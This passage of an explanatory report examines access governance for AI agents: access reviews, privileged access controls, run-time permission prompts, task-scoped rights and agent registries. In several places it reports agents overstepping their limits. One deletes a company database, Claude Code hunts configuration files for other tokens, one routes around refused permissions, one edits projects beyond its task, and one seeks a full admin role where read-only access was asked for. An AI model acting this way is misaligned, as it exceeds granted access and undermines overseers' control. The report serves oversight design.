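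In 5,541 of the 6,590 skills, at least some of the excess came from the written instructions. A company that scans only the code would miss many of these. Someone has to read the instructions and know the job well enough to see that a step doesn't belong. An employee who installs a skill to save time is unlikely to be that person.

### Who owned the grant

In January 2024, Microsoft detected that the hacking group Midnight Blizzard had broken into its systems. iTnews' *Russian threat group crafted malicious OAuth apps to breach Microsoft*, which quotes Microsoft's blog post, says the attackers first got into an old test tenant by trying likely passwords on many accounts. The tenant had no multi-factor authentication. The attackers then took over what Microsoft (2024) calls a "legacy test OAuth application", which had elevated access to the company's corporate environment. They created more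 applications, plus a user account that could consent to them, and used the old application to grant the new ones access to corporate mailboxes.

Microsoft's phrase indicates the application's age and purpose but not its owner. Somebody must have configured its access to the corporate environment, presumably for a test. Even if someone was supposed to check later whether the test was over, the access was still in place when the attackers arrived. The division between tenants may have contributed, though this is a guess. The people looking after a test tenant have little reason to consider it important, and the people protecting the corporate tenant may not see a test application as their responsibility.

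The case also shows a weakness in counting permissions. The old application could grant roles to other applications, so a single leftover permission was enough to create new ones. A simple count would have treated it the same as permission to read a stock level.

Salesloft, a sales software company, lost control of permissions that belonged partly to its customers. Its product Drift connected to customers' Salesforce accounts, where they keep sales records. iTnews' *Salesloft hacked via GitHub and AWS in March, Mandiant finds* describes Drift as an artificial intelligence chat agent. According to the Salesloft statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, attackers had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They then entered Drift's cloud environment, took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations and used them to read the customers' data. CyberScoop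 noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed by September 2025 that the theft affected them. Security Affairs' *Hackers breached Salesloft's GitHub in March* names Google, Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks among the affected customers. Several of these companies sell security products, so a lack of expertise is a poor explanation for the theft.

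Each of those grants had owners in two companies. Someone at the customer had agreed to connect Drift and could have disconnected it. Salesloft stored the token and was better placed to notice its theft. The customer would have had to answer to its own clients for data lost through a system it didn't run.

Removing stale rights would have helped Microsoft, but it might not have helped Drift's customers. Many of them were presumably still using the product, so a reviewer who checked whether the company still needed the connection would have correctly concluded that it did. It would have been more useful to ask whoever is responsible for the Salesforce data how many of the company's sales records a chat agent needs to read.

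In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database at PocketOS, a software company. An agent can do that only if a credential within its reach allows deletion, and who owned that permission depends on how the credential got there. If someone gave the agent the permission for its task, that person approved too much, and a second person might have caught the mistake. If the permission was left over from other work, the person who created it may never have considered that an agent would use it, just as the developer of the nightly import program didn't expect a colleague to copy the secret.

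## Whether access reviews and privileged access controls work

An unneeded permission stays in place until someone removes it, so companies run *access reviews*, also called recertification, in which someone confirms or removes each entitlement on the company's accounts. Companies also use *privileged access management* (PAM), which puts stricter controls on their most powerful accounts. Some agents stop and ask a person before taking a risky action. All of these controls depend on many decisions about access, and researchers have measured how well people and software make them.

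### From exported list to removal

Gazos and Osmanoglu, in *Access Review and Certification*, list the main steps of a review: finding the right reviewer, sending them the request, checking the entitlements and revoking any inappropriate ones. For the purchasing agent, that might work as follows:

1. The IAM team exports the agent's entitlements from the finance system, the contract repository and any other system it knows the agent uses.
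2. The team chooses a reviewer, such as the head of procurement, and sends them the list.
3. The head of procurement confirms or rejects each entitlement.
4. Administrators of the finance system and the repository remove the rejected ones.
5. The IAM team files the answers for the auditors.

The list can be hard to read. The right to change suppliers' bank details might appear as "AP_VEND_MNT_2", which the engineer who set up the finance system would understand but the head of procurement would not. The IAM team could send the list to the engineer instead, but the engineer may not know whether the agent ever needs to change bank details.

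Approving an entitlement also carries little risk for the reviewer. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, point out that people quickly notice a wrongful removal, and the reviewer alone gets the blame. A wrongful approval may go unnoticed for years, and everyone who approved it before shares the responsibility. Making approval more laborious doesn't necessarily help. One expert they interviewed had required a written note for each authorisation, and a user typed question marks into every box.

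Even when a reviewer correctly rejects an entitlement, the agent may keep it. NHIMG's *access review failure is a visibility problem not just process*, a trade commentary, warns that an entitlement can stay active long after the decision if removal depends on a ticket queue or a follow-up email. The auditors' file would then show that the reviewer rejected the agent's right to approve payments, while the agent could still approve them. The IAM team can catch this by exporting the list of entitlements again a week later and comparing it with the list that was reviewed.

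### What happens when people review access

Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2009), in *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management*, interviewed 13 administrators at two universities and three non-profit organisations. Most of them managed access to rooms rather than files. The people who decided who should have access usually couldn't see or change the settings, and the people who could change them often didn't know what the settings should be. One administrator sent the decision-makers access lists to check every month. Two of the recipients said they checked them only once or twice a year, and occasionally found someone who shouldn't have had access.

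The sample was small and included no for-profit companies, so it can't show how common these problems are. It does show that people who are sent a list don't always review it. Bauer and colleagues also recall that the bank Société Générale reported a $7.2 billion loss in 2008 after an employee moved from monitoring trades to making them and kept access rights from the old job.

Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, interviewed people about access reviews and identified five difficulties: scale, technical complexity, frequency, human error and exceptional cases. They designed a new review screen and compared it with two commercial systems in a test with 340 participants. The new screen made reviewers more efficient in five of seven scenarios, but it improved accuracy in only one and reduced it in another.

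Baumer and colleagues got a similar result when they changed the default answer. They recruited 102 people from a German university setting, mostly students of business informatics and IT security, and gave them a one-page description of a fictional marketing department. Each participant reviewed 160 authorisations, half of them excessive. One group started with "accept" selected for every authorisation, another with "reject", and a third with nothing selected.

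| Default answer | Average time | Authorisations removed (80 were excessive) | Excessive share of what remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 67.5 | 21.0% |
| Accept | 19 minutes | 66.1 | 20.8% |
| Reject | 21 minutes | 77.2 | 22.9% |

A default of "reject" led people to remove more, but they also removed more access that the fictional employees needed. The differences in accuracy between the groups weren't statistically significant. Participants with a default answer did find the work less frustrating. (Two of the researchers work for Nexis, which makes the review software they used.)

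Across all three groups, participants removed roughly three-quarters of the excessive authorisations, but their conditions were unusually good. They had a short list, a clear description of everyone's job and no risk of annoying colleagues. Results looked much worse at a real organisation studied in *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021), where, according to Baumer and colleagues, reviewers removed just 1.2% of the authorisations they checked. Ten IAM experts estimated that about 23% of authorisations in medium and large organisations are excessive.

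The 23% is an estimate for organisations in general, and the organisation in the real case may have had less excessive access to remove, especially if earlier reviews had worked. It therefore does not follow that its reviewers missed 95% of the excessive access. But the experiment suggests that people can recognise much of the excessive access when someone tells them what each job involves. Reviewers of an agent would need the same kind of description, including which tools it uses and why.

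Speed alone is a poor sign of carelessness. Time spent had no significant relationship with accuracy in the experiment, although the six participants who finished in six minutes or less did noticeably worse than average. Participants' ratings of their own performance were a better guide, correlating with accuracy at about 0.6. A company could therefore learn something by asking reviewers how well they think they did, as long as they won't get into trouble for answering honestly.

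### How long a review takes

Suppose a company has 2,000 agents with 15 entitlements each. A full review requires 30,000 decisions. At one minute per decision, that takes 500 hours, or twelve and a half 40-hour weeks, so a quarterly review would occupy one person full-time for almost the whole quarter.

The one-minute figure is a guess. Baumer and colleagues' participants averaged about eight seconds per decision, which would reduce the total to about 69 hours. Finding out what access someone has can take much longer. *An Inverse Approach to Windows' Resource-Based Permission Mechanism* (2023) reports that checking one user's rights to ten folders through the standard Windows screens took an average of 14.47 minutes. At that rate, looking up 30,000 entitlements would take more than 720 hours, not including the time to make decisions.

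The time might be worth it if reviews removed a lot of access. If reviewers removed 1.2% of the entitlements, as in the real case, they would remove 360, or one for every 83 minutes of review. If 23% of the entitlements were excessive, more than 6,500 unneeded ones would remain.

Companies can reduce the number of review decisions. ISACA's *Rethinking User Access Certifications* suggests sorting access by risk, for example by reviewing high-risk access every quarter and read-only access once a year. Companies can also make every entitlement expire unless someone renews it. The table below assumes that three of each agent's 15 entitlements are high-risk, and that 23% of entitlements go unrenewed at their first expiry because nobody needs them.

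| Arrangement | Decisions a year | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything every quarter | 120,000 | 2,000 |
| Review high-risk entitlements quarterly and the rest yearly | 48,000 | 800 |
| Let everything expire quarterly unless renewed | 92,400 | 1,540 |
| Let high-risk entitlements expire quarterly and the rest yearly | 36,960 | 616 |
| Review 40 shared templates every quarter | 2,400 | 40 |

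Expiry alone saves less time than sorting by risk, because someone still has to renew every entitlement an agent needs. Its main advantage is that access ends if nobody acts, but this is also its main danger, because a busy manager who overlooks a renewal could stop supplier payments. If the manager renews everything without looking, expiry saves no time and removes no access.

The last row assumes that the company creates its 2,000 agents from 40 templates, about 50 agents for each, and that a reviewer makes one decision for each of a template's 15 entitlements. Reviewing by template saves by far the most time. But it works only if all the agents from a template do the same job, and a reviewer's mistake would affect about 50 agents.

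Microsoft's *Review access to groups and applications in access reviews* describes a tool that can recommend removing access from users who haven't signed in for 30 days or whose access differs from their peers'. A reviewer can accept its recommendations for every unreviewed user at once. This makes a large review much quicker, but whoever chose the 30-day limit then makes much of the decision. Baumer and colleagues raise this concern about default answers in general, saying that when reviewers stop thinking through each case, the person who set the defaults shares responsibility for the result.

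### What the rules require for software accounts

Baumer and colleagues name several laws and standards that lead organisations to review access, including the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act on financial reporting, the Basel III banking rules and the US health privacy law HIPAA. Two widely used sets of security requirements cover accounts used by software more directly.

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, and many companies adopt it voluntarily. Three of its controls matter most here:

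- AC-2, on account management, covers service accounts as well as people's accounts. The organisation must assign account managers, specify each account's privileges, require approval for new accounts and review accounts at an interval it chooses. It must also tell the account managers when nobody needs an account any longer.
- AC-5, on separation of duties, requires the organisation to identify duties that different people should perform and to set access accordingly. For example, the people who run access controls shouldn't also run the audit of those controls.
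- AC-6 requires least privilege, for software as well as people. An enhancement to it adds periodic reviews of privileges and the removal of unneeded ones.

PCI DSS, the security standard for organisations that handle payment cards, has a separate review requirement for accounts belonging to applications and systems. Under requirement 7.2.5.1, mandatory since March 2025, the organisation must periodically check that each account's access still suits its function and correct anything inappropriate. Management must acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate. The organisation decides how often to review these accounts through a documented risk analysis, whereas it must review people's accounts at least every six months.

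Neither document specifies who should review a particular agent. NIST names the role of account manager but lets the organisation choose who fills it and who approves new accounts. PCI DSS makes management responsible for the final acknowledgement, but "management" could mean the head of procurement or a security executive who doesn't know about the purchasing agent.

The way an agent gets its access also affects which review covers it. An agent with its own identity or a service account should appear in the review of software accounts. If it uses an employee's login, the company will probably review its access as part of the employee's. If that employee is a procurement manager, the reviewer would correctly conclude that the manager needs to be able to approve payments, but wouldn't consider whether the agent does.

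An auditor can fairly easily check that a review took place and that someone signed it, but checking whether the reviewer made the right decisions would mean repeating much of the work.

### Privileged access management

PAM usually combines four controls:

- A *vault* stores the secrets of powerful accounts, so people and programs don't keep their own copies. It can release a secret for one session and change it afterwards.
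- *Just-in-time access* gives someone a powerful right when they need it and removes it after a set time.
- *Session recording* keeps a record of what someone did with a powerful account.
- *Emergency accounts*, also called break-glass accounts, allow access when the normal process is too slow or has failed. Someone should check every use of them afterwards.

A vault could have stopped the developer of the nightly import program from pasting a secret into the code. Leftover secrets matter more with agents because, as NIST warns, agents can find and use them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's coding agent, Claude Code, met a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. But neither a vault nor a safer API key narrows an account's rights.

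Session recording helps investigators after something goes wrong, and it can show which agent made a change even if several share an account. With 2,000 agents, though, nobody will watch most of the recordings. Just-in-time access deals more directly with leftover rights, because the rights expire automatically. Someone, or a rule, still has to decide on each request. If the rule approves every request, an agent effectively has the right all the time.

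Emergency access is a difficult exception. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) calls it a recognised clinical requirement, since a doctor treating an unconscious patient can't wait for an administrator. A company might need an emergency account to stop a runaway agent when the usual administrator is away. Giving the agent itself such an account would be risky, because it might treat an ordinary denial of access as an emergency.

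Vendors offer some evidence that PAM reduces standing access. Multiplier's *How Regular Access Reviews Prevent IT Security Breaches* reports that one company, Stavvy, cut privileged access by 85% after moving to time-limited access, with more than 1,300 grants expiring automatically. Multiplier sells access management software and chose which customer to describe. The 85% figure also measures the reduction in access, not whether incidents fell.

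The independent studies are more about how people get around access controls. *How users bypass access control* examined 118 people's experiences at a multinational company and what they said they did in response. It argues that the problems often remain invisible to the people who make security decisions. For example, Bauer and colleagues found that one administrator refused to add exceptions to the door system, so the security guards kept their own list of people they could let into certain rooms. Anyone reviewing the system's records would have missed the people on that list.

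In another organisation in that study, staff wanted to keep using a former employee's account so that a replacement could start work. The administrator objected because nobody could then tell who was using it. A team that has to wait a week for an agent's access might likewise run the agent on a colleague's account.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a form of just-in-time access that agents could take into account when they plan. An agent would permanently hold a few basic rights and could request more within limits set by its owner. The extra rights would expire, and holding them would use up a budget. More powerful rights would use more of the budget, with suggested weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering.

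The system would also raise the cost as an agent approached a dangerous combination of untrusted input, sensitive data and the ability to change things or send data out. It would multiply the cost by 1.5 for an agent with one of the three and by 3 for an agent with two, and it would refuse the third. If the budget ran out, the owner would get one combined request instead of a stream of prompts. Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested the idea, and they leave open whether an agent would use the cost information reliably.

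### Asking a person at run time

A coding agent may ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of these prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gave a newer figure of 97%.

Judging these reviews requires knowing how often people approve harmful requests. A high overall approval rate doesn't prove that they aren't paying attention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful. A perfectly careful user approves the other 980, or 98%, while a user who never reads anything approves 100%. A third user who refuses 70 harmless requests because they prefer a different approach, but approves all 20 harmful ones, has an approval rate of 93% and prevents no harm.

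Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands when an AI agent asks for permission to run them. The 1,053 paid testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study, and in each session Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, an automated check that uses an AI model to review the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

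The decline over a session is good evidence of fatigue. The 13.6% may be too low for ordinary work, since the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to run the comparison, because it was making auto mode the default for several of its plans. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it.

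Developers' own accounts are more mixed. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default.
- 33.6% had become less careful over time.
- 76.6% checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely.
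- 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrator rights on a machine.

These answers suggest that many developers check only some requests closely, which is reasonable if they can recognise the risky ones. But the answers are self-reported, and developers may overstate how careful they are. The researchers recruited participants through professional contacts and social media, so practitioners with strong views about permissions may have been more likely to take part.

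The interviews also show the limits of approving one action at a time. After one developer refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on in another way, and the developer couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Another developer gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, but it changed others too. Salerno and colleagues conclude that permission systems should separate what an agent may do from what the user wanted. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because users click "allow" when they are tired as well as when they trust the agent.

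Setting rules in advance might avoid this fatigue. Yan (2026) tested this approach in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Some participants approved each action, some had a model review the actions, and some set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

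People who wrote rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in their group. The three designs differed in several ways, so Yan can't say exactly why the rules did worse. Some participants may also have been happy with an action they hadn't requested.

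A company could have software make these decisions instead of individual users, but the software makes mistakes too. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

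Auto mode also changes who approves actions. Anthropic writes most of the model's instructions, and customers can add their own trusted systems, prohibited actions and exceptions. In one case inside Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control, but auto mode blocked it. A tired employee might well have approved the role, and reviewers would then have found it at the next access review with no good explanation.

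### Rights for one task at a time

Withholding unnecessary rights before an agent starts doesn't depend on anyone spotting a dangerous request later. Agents do use power they don't need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested software that reads a task description and predicts which rights the agent will need. The September 2026 evaluation used 600 tasks at a fictional company with six departments. Each task listed the rights it required, out of 15 possible. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100.

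Each right counted for one, two or three points depending on its risk, so an agent with all 15 rights had 31 points of exposure. Limiting agents to the rights their department might need removed 27.9% of those points. Adding the task-based model raised the reduction to 84.4%, leaving an average of about 4.9 points per task. Only about half a point of that came from rights the task didn't need.

The comparison with an agent that has all 15 rights overstates the system's benefit, since few companies would grant them all. The department limits are a more realistic starting point, and the model still removed 78.3% of the exposure they left. But this measure also counts removing rights the agent needs as an improvement, and the combined system removed at least one necessary right in 23% of the test tasks.

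Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for practical use. Necessary rights should be withheld from fewer than 10% of tasks, and precision, the share of granted rights that were correct, should be at least 0.90. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, withheld necessary rights from only 11% of tasks but gave unneeded rights to 42%, compared with 23% for the small model at similar settings.

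Noyan also tried fixed rules against dangerous combinations of rights, such as reading a database and sending web requests. The rules added nothing while the task-based model was working. Without the model, they reduced the exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Noyan suggests applying such rules only when an agent tries to use both rights.

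Invented tasks are a common compromise in this field because, as *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* notes, real access policies and logs are rarely public. The tasks were also all legitimate. An attacker who could alter a task's description might get the model to grant extra rights, but Noyan has not yet tested this.

Task-based rights could also replace the work of reviewing access with a similar amount of work handling requests. If each of the company's 2,000 agents did one task a day and 23% of those tasks required a right the agent lacked, people would receive 460 requests a day. At one minute each, these would take nearly eight hours a day, or about 1,900 hours over 250 working days, compared with 2,000 hours for reviewing every entitlement each quarter.

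## Naming a person responsible for each agent

A person has to answer for the decision to grant an agent rights, whether the agent requests them for each task or keeps them until the next review. A company can record that person in an *agent registry*, a central list of its agents. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Strata in autumn 2025, only 21% of organisations kept such a list in real time. Microsoft, AWS and Google Cloud have released registries since then.

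### What a registry records

Microsoft's registry is part of Agent 365, a product it released in May 2026. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026), the registry automatically records each agent's owner, the platform it was built on, where it is published, its lifecycle stage and its intended users. Administrators can use the registry to find agents that are unused, duplicated or ownerless. Microsoft describes ownerless agents as those whose creators have left the organisation.

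These lists can be long. Simform, a technology consultancy, citing a Microsoft earnings call, reports nearly 40 million registered agents across "tens of thousands" of companies two months after the launch. That is an average of roughly 400 to 2,000 agents per company.

A second list, in Microsoft's login system Entra, covers agents' identities. Microsoft says the list shows each identity's status, owners, sponsors, permissions and sign-in records, and that anyone with an ordinary Entra account can view it. Entra also had its own registry, but Entra Diff (2026) carries a notice that Microsoft would start retiring the registry's pages on 1 May in favour of Agent 365.

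The two lists don't match exactly. Simform notes that agents built with Agent Builder, a simple tool, don't use Entra agent identities, so they have no sponsor in Entra. In Microsoft Foundry, a platform for developers, all the unpublished agents in a project share one identity. The sponsor of that identity is responsible for several agents, and the sign-in records may not show which agent did what.

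### Owners, sponsors and managers in Entra

Entra has three roles for the people connected to an agent. The table follows Microsoft's definitions, with one later correction.

| Role | Who can hold it | Compulsory? | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | People, including guests, and software, but not groups | No | Change settings and credentials, name owners and sponsors, disable, re-enable, delete and restore the agent | Covers only the agents or templates assigned to that owner |
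| Sponsor | People, including guests, and some types of group | Yes, when someone creates an agent identity or a template | Request access, disable the agent, delete it recoverably, change its sponsors | Can't change settings or credentials, re-enable or restore |
| Manager | Individual people | No | Request access for the agent's user account | Can't modify or delete the agent |

The owner is responsible for the technical side of the agent and is usually a developer or an IT administrator. The manager has the least power of the three roles. This role is for agents that have their own user account, which lets them have a mailbox or join a chat as an employee would.

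Microsoft's page is inconsistent about whether sponsors can re-enable an agent. One paragraph lists "enabling" among their powers, and another reserves it for owners. The change log *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* records that Microsoft later corrected its documentation, and sponsors can't re-enable an agent. If the head of procurement disables the purchasing agent because of a suspicious order that turns out to be genuine, an owner or administrator has to re-enable it.

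Because owners are optional and can be software, administrators may be the only people who can change an agent's credentials. Software owners are useful when a service creates and deletes thousands of short-lived agents and needs to do so without waiting for a person. But the sponsor may then be the only person named on the agent's record, and Microsoft deliberately gives sponsors no technical control.

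Semperis, a security company that tested a preview of the system, explains that an agent identity has no credentials of its own and uses those of the blueprint, or template, it came from. Whoever owns the blueprint therefore controls how every agent made from it logs in.

Ownership consists of six powers. The sponsor justifies permissions, reviews them and answers for their misuse. The agent's owner configures them, and either person can revoke them. Neither role includes the sixth power, approval. The owner of the finance system has no role unless someone makes them an approver for requests that involve it.

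### Creating the agent and asking for more access

Suppose an engineer builds the purchasing agent in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft tool for making agents. According to Simform, the tool creates the agent's identity immediately, before anyone has reviewed or published the agent, and companies haven't been able to opt out since July 2026.

If nobody names a sponsor, Entra assigns the user making the request, in this case the engineer. If the engineer names the head of procurement, Entra doesn't also add the engineer. People with administrator roles for agents don't become sponsors automatically, so that they don't end up responsible for everyone's agents. A program that creates an agent with no user signed in must name at least one sponsor.

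These defaults ensure that each agent has a named person, but it may be the wrong one. The engineer knows how the agent works but perhaps very little about whether procurement still needs it. Accepting the default takes no effort, while finding the right person may mean asking many teams, which is why Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* rates assigning sponsors as medium effort.

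If the agent later needs to read contracts, Entra can allow this through an *access package*, a bundle of group memberships, permissions and roles that a company makes available on request. The sponsor or owner can request one for the agent, an administrator can assign it directly, or the agent can request it itself. Requests go to the approvers the company chose for that package. If the agent makes the request, the sponsor doesn't have to be involved.

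As an access package nears its end date, the sponsor gets a warning and can ask for an extension, which may need new approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access. As long as whoever set up the package gave it an end date, an inattentive sponsor is more likely to cause an interrupted purchase than a permission that lasts for years.

An agent can also gain permissions without a request that its sponsor would see. Agents can inherit permissions from their blueprint, and one setting passes on every permission of a given type that the blueprint has for an application, including any added later. An engineer who adds a permission to the blueprint for one agent could give it to every agent based on that blueprint. Microsoft recommends starting with a fixed list of essential permissions instead.

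### When the sponsor leaves

Microsoft's own pages are inconsistent about what happens when a sponsor leaves the company. Microsoft says in its governance overview that sponsorship is "automatically transferred to their manager", but Simform says this happens only if an administrator has set up a workflow for it.

Microsoft's documentation supports Simform's account. *Lifecycle Workflow built-in tasks* describes a task called "Transfer agent identity sponsorships to manager", which finds every agent identity sponsored by a person who is leaving and replaces that person with their manager. The task works only if the directory lists a manager for that person, and Microsoft gives no alternative for people without one. Administrators choose the task when building a workflow for people who move or leave, according to Microsoft's instructions for sponsor workflows.

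Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios*, however, says that without these workflows an agent passes silently to the manager through "automatic succession". But none of the operational instructions explain how this succession works, and a transfer task for leavers would be redundant if it always happened. The overview may describe an earlier design. An apparently older version of the instructions, which marks the tasks as previews, lists only two, both of which send emails about a change of sponsor. The sample text for one of these emails tells the manager that they "have taken over" the sponsorships.

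A company should assume that an agent whose sponsor leaves won't be reassigned until an administrator has built a workflow to do it. It can check by looking up the agents of someone who left last month. The workflow is worth having even if reassignment is automatic, because without it the sponsor is either a former employee or a manager who hasn't been told.

The transfer can also make a poor successor responsible for an agent. The task applies to people who change jobs inside the company as well as to those who leave. If the personnel system has already updated an employee's record when the task runs, the task might transfer responsibility to the employee's new manager, who doesn't know about the purchasing agent.

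Sponsorships would also tend to accumulate with senior managers if each departing sponsor's agents passed to that person's manager. Suppose a head of procurement has 20 staff who each sponsor five agents, and three of them leave every year. The head would gain 15 agents a year, or 45 after three years, unless the head passed some on. If the head then left, all 45 would go to someone even further from the work.

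For agents outside Entra's scheme, Pentyala (2026) describes a rule in Agent 365 that gives ownerless agents to the previous owner's manager, after showing the administrator which agents it will affect. The rule covers only agents from Agent Builder and, like the Entra task, needs a manager on record. Microsoft also lets administrators choose a new owner by hand, but only for agents from Agent Builder and Copilot Studio. The new owner gets any files the old one uploaded, which could unexpectedly include confidential ones.

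### Reconfirmation and inactivity

A workflow for people who move or leave is not triggered when a project ends but everyone involved stays. In May 2026, a customer asked on an event page (Perina, 2026) whether Microsoft had a policy requiring people to reconfirm periodically that they still used an agent. A Microsoft employee replied that companies could require such checks but that "today, they're handled manually".

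Microsoft has since documented policies for this, which are still in preview. An administrator can require periodic reconfirmation, set a minimum number of sponsors, or watch for inactive agents. The policy can send notifications, allow a grace period and then take action against the agent. The minimum matters because the rule described above applies when someone creates the agent, and the need for a policy to detect missing sponsors suggests that an agent can lose them later.

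A separate default policy covers only inactivity. Once an administrator turns it on, it notifies an agent's owners after 60 days without use, disables the agent after 90 days and deletes it a year later. Since an agent may have no owner, the administrator can also choose someone else to receive the warnings.

This would switch off many abandoned agents with no effort from their sponsors, but it would also switch off an agent with a once-a-year job, such as closing the company's books. The year before deletion leaves time to notice, though the sponsor would need an owner or administrator to turn the agent back on.

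Checking for inactivity also misses agents that keep running after they are no longer needed. A purchasing agent that checks stock every morning for a warehouse the company no longer uses will never look inactive. Only asking the sponsor to reconfirm that the agent is needed could catch this, provided the sponsor thinks about the question before answering.

### Switching an agent off

Sponsors and owners can disable an agent from their own account pages, without going through the IAM team. This blocks the agent from signing in and getting new tokens. The agent keeps its entitlements, so re-enabling it restores its access.

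Administrators can disable a blueprint, which stops every agent made from it. The blueprint's maker can disable it in every tenant that uses it, which may cause agents at other companies to fail. An administrator can also block all agent identities in the company with a single access policy. Microsoft warns that this could break existing products and push teams towards less visible kinds of account.

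Even the company-wide block doesn't cover every case. According to the change log, policies aimed at agent identities don't apply when an agent acts on behalf of a signed-in user, because Entra treats the user as the one requesting access. If a security team blocked every agent identity during an incident, agents with delegated access could keep running.

The registry's own block button is also more limited for agents built in SharePoint or Foundry, where it affects only whether people can use the agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Someone responding to an incident would need to know this, but the sponsor of a Foundry agent probably wouldn't know it.

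### Okta, AWS and Google Cloud

Okta has one role, the human owner, where Microsoft has two, the owner and the sponsor. In Okta's *Manage AI agents*, an overview of an early version, administrators do the technical setup, while the human owner certifies the agent's purpose, approves its access requirements and oversees its compliance. This makes Okta's owner closer to Microsoft's sponsor than to Microsoft's owner. The important difference is that an Okta owner both certifies the purpose and approves the access, while a Microsoft sponsor who wants more access for an agent normally has to ask someone else.

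The overview says each agent has a human owner, but Okta's *Add AI agents manually*, which gives the steps for registering an agent, marks owners as optional. A company can choose up to five people or one group with at least two members. Okta recommends at least two owners so that an agent always has one. This handles departures more simply than a transfer workflow, but it fails if both owners leave in the same reorganisation.

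AWS's registry is mainly a catalogue that helps developers find agents and tools to reuse. According to AWS's *Concepts and terminology*, an administrator decides whether new records need manual review or are approved automatically. In AWS's *Curating the registry*, curators check records against the company's own standards and approve or reject them. A company could require a named sponsor as one of those standards. In the AWS announcement, quoted by InfoQ (2026), a Southwest Airlines executive says every agent at the airline carries "standardized ownership metadata".

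Approving an agent's record in AWS's registry doesn't approve each thing the agent can reach. When a curator deprecates a record, developers can no longer find it in searches, but disabling the agent's credentials is a separate step. InfoQ reports that changing a record returns it to draft, so someone has to approve it again. This slows down teams that update their agents often, as InfoQ notes, but it may help with reviews because it makes a second person look at an agent when something has changed, which an annual review may not.

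Google Cloud made its agent identities and registry generally available in July 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls*). Google Cloud's *Key concepts* defines an agent's identity as a service account or workload identity attached to the computing resource the agent runs on. For an agent on Google's own agent platform, the identifier includes the organisation, project and location. Investigators can use this identifier to reliably trace the agent to the machine, but it doesn't include a person's name. They can trace the project to a person only if the company has recorded who runs it.

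Only Microsoft's documentation clearly requires each agent to have a responsible human or group. That is a strength, but a default that nobody thought about can satisfy the requirement.

### What a name does not show

SC Media, covering a talk about Okta's products, compares an agent's owner to a dog's owner, who is at fault if the dog bites someone. Unlike most dog owners, however, the sponsor listed in a registry may not know about the agent. They may have inherited it in a transfer or become its sponsor by default while trying out a tool.

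The person named may no longer work for the company. Simform says Entra doesn't act on its own when a sponsor's account is disabled. Rencore, which sells software for governing Microsoft systems, counts the deactivated owners of each agent identity, which suggests that some companies have agents with such owners. These agents are effectively orphaned accounts, but they may be harder to find than agents with an empty owner field because their records still list a name.

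Even a sponsor who knows about the agent may not understand its permissions. Under the fixed-list setting, an agent can inherit up to 40 permissions for each of ten applications, 400 in all, and the head of procurement may find them as hard to read as the lists in an access review. Sponsors can reconfirm that an agent is still needed without looking at the list, so a diligent sponsor could truthfully confirm the agent every six months and still leave it with permissions it doesn't need.

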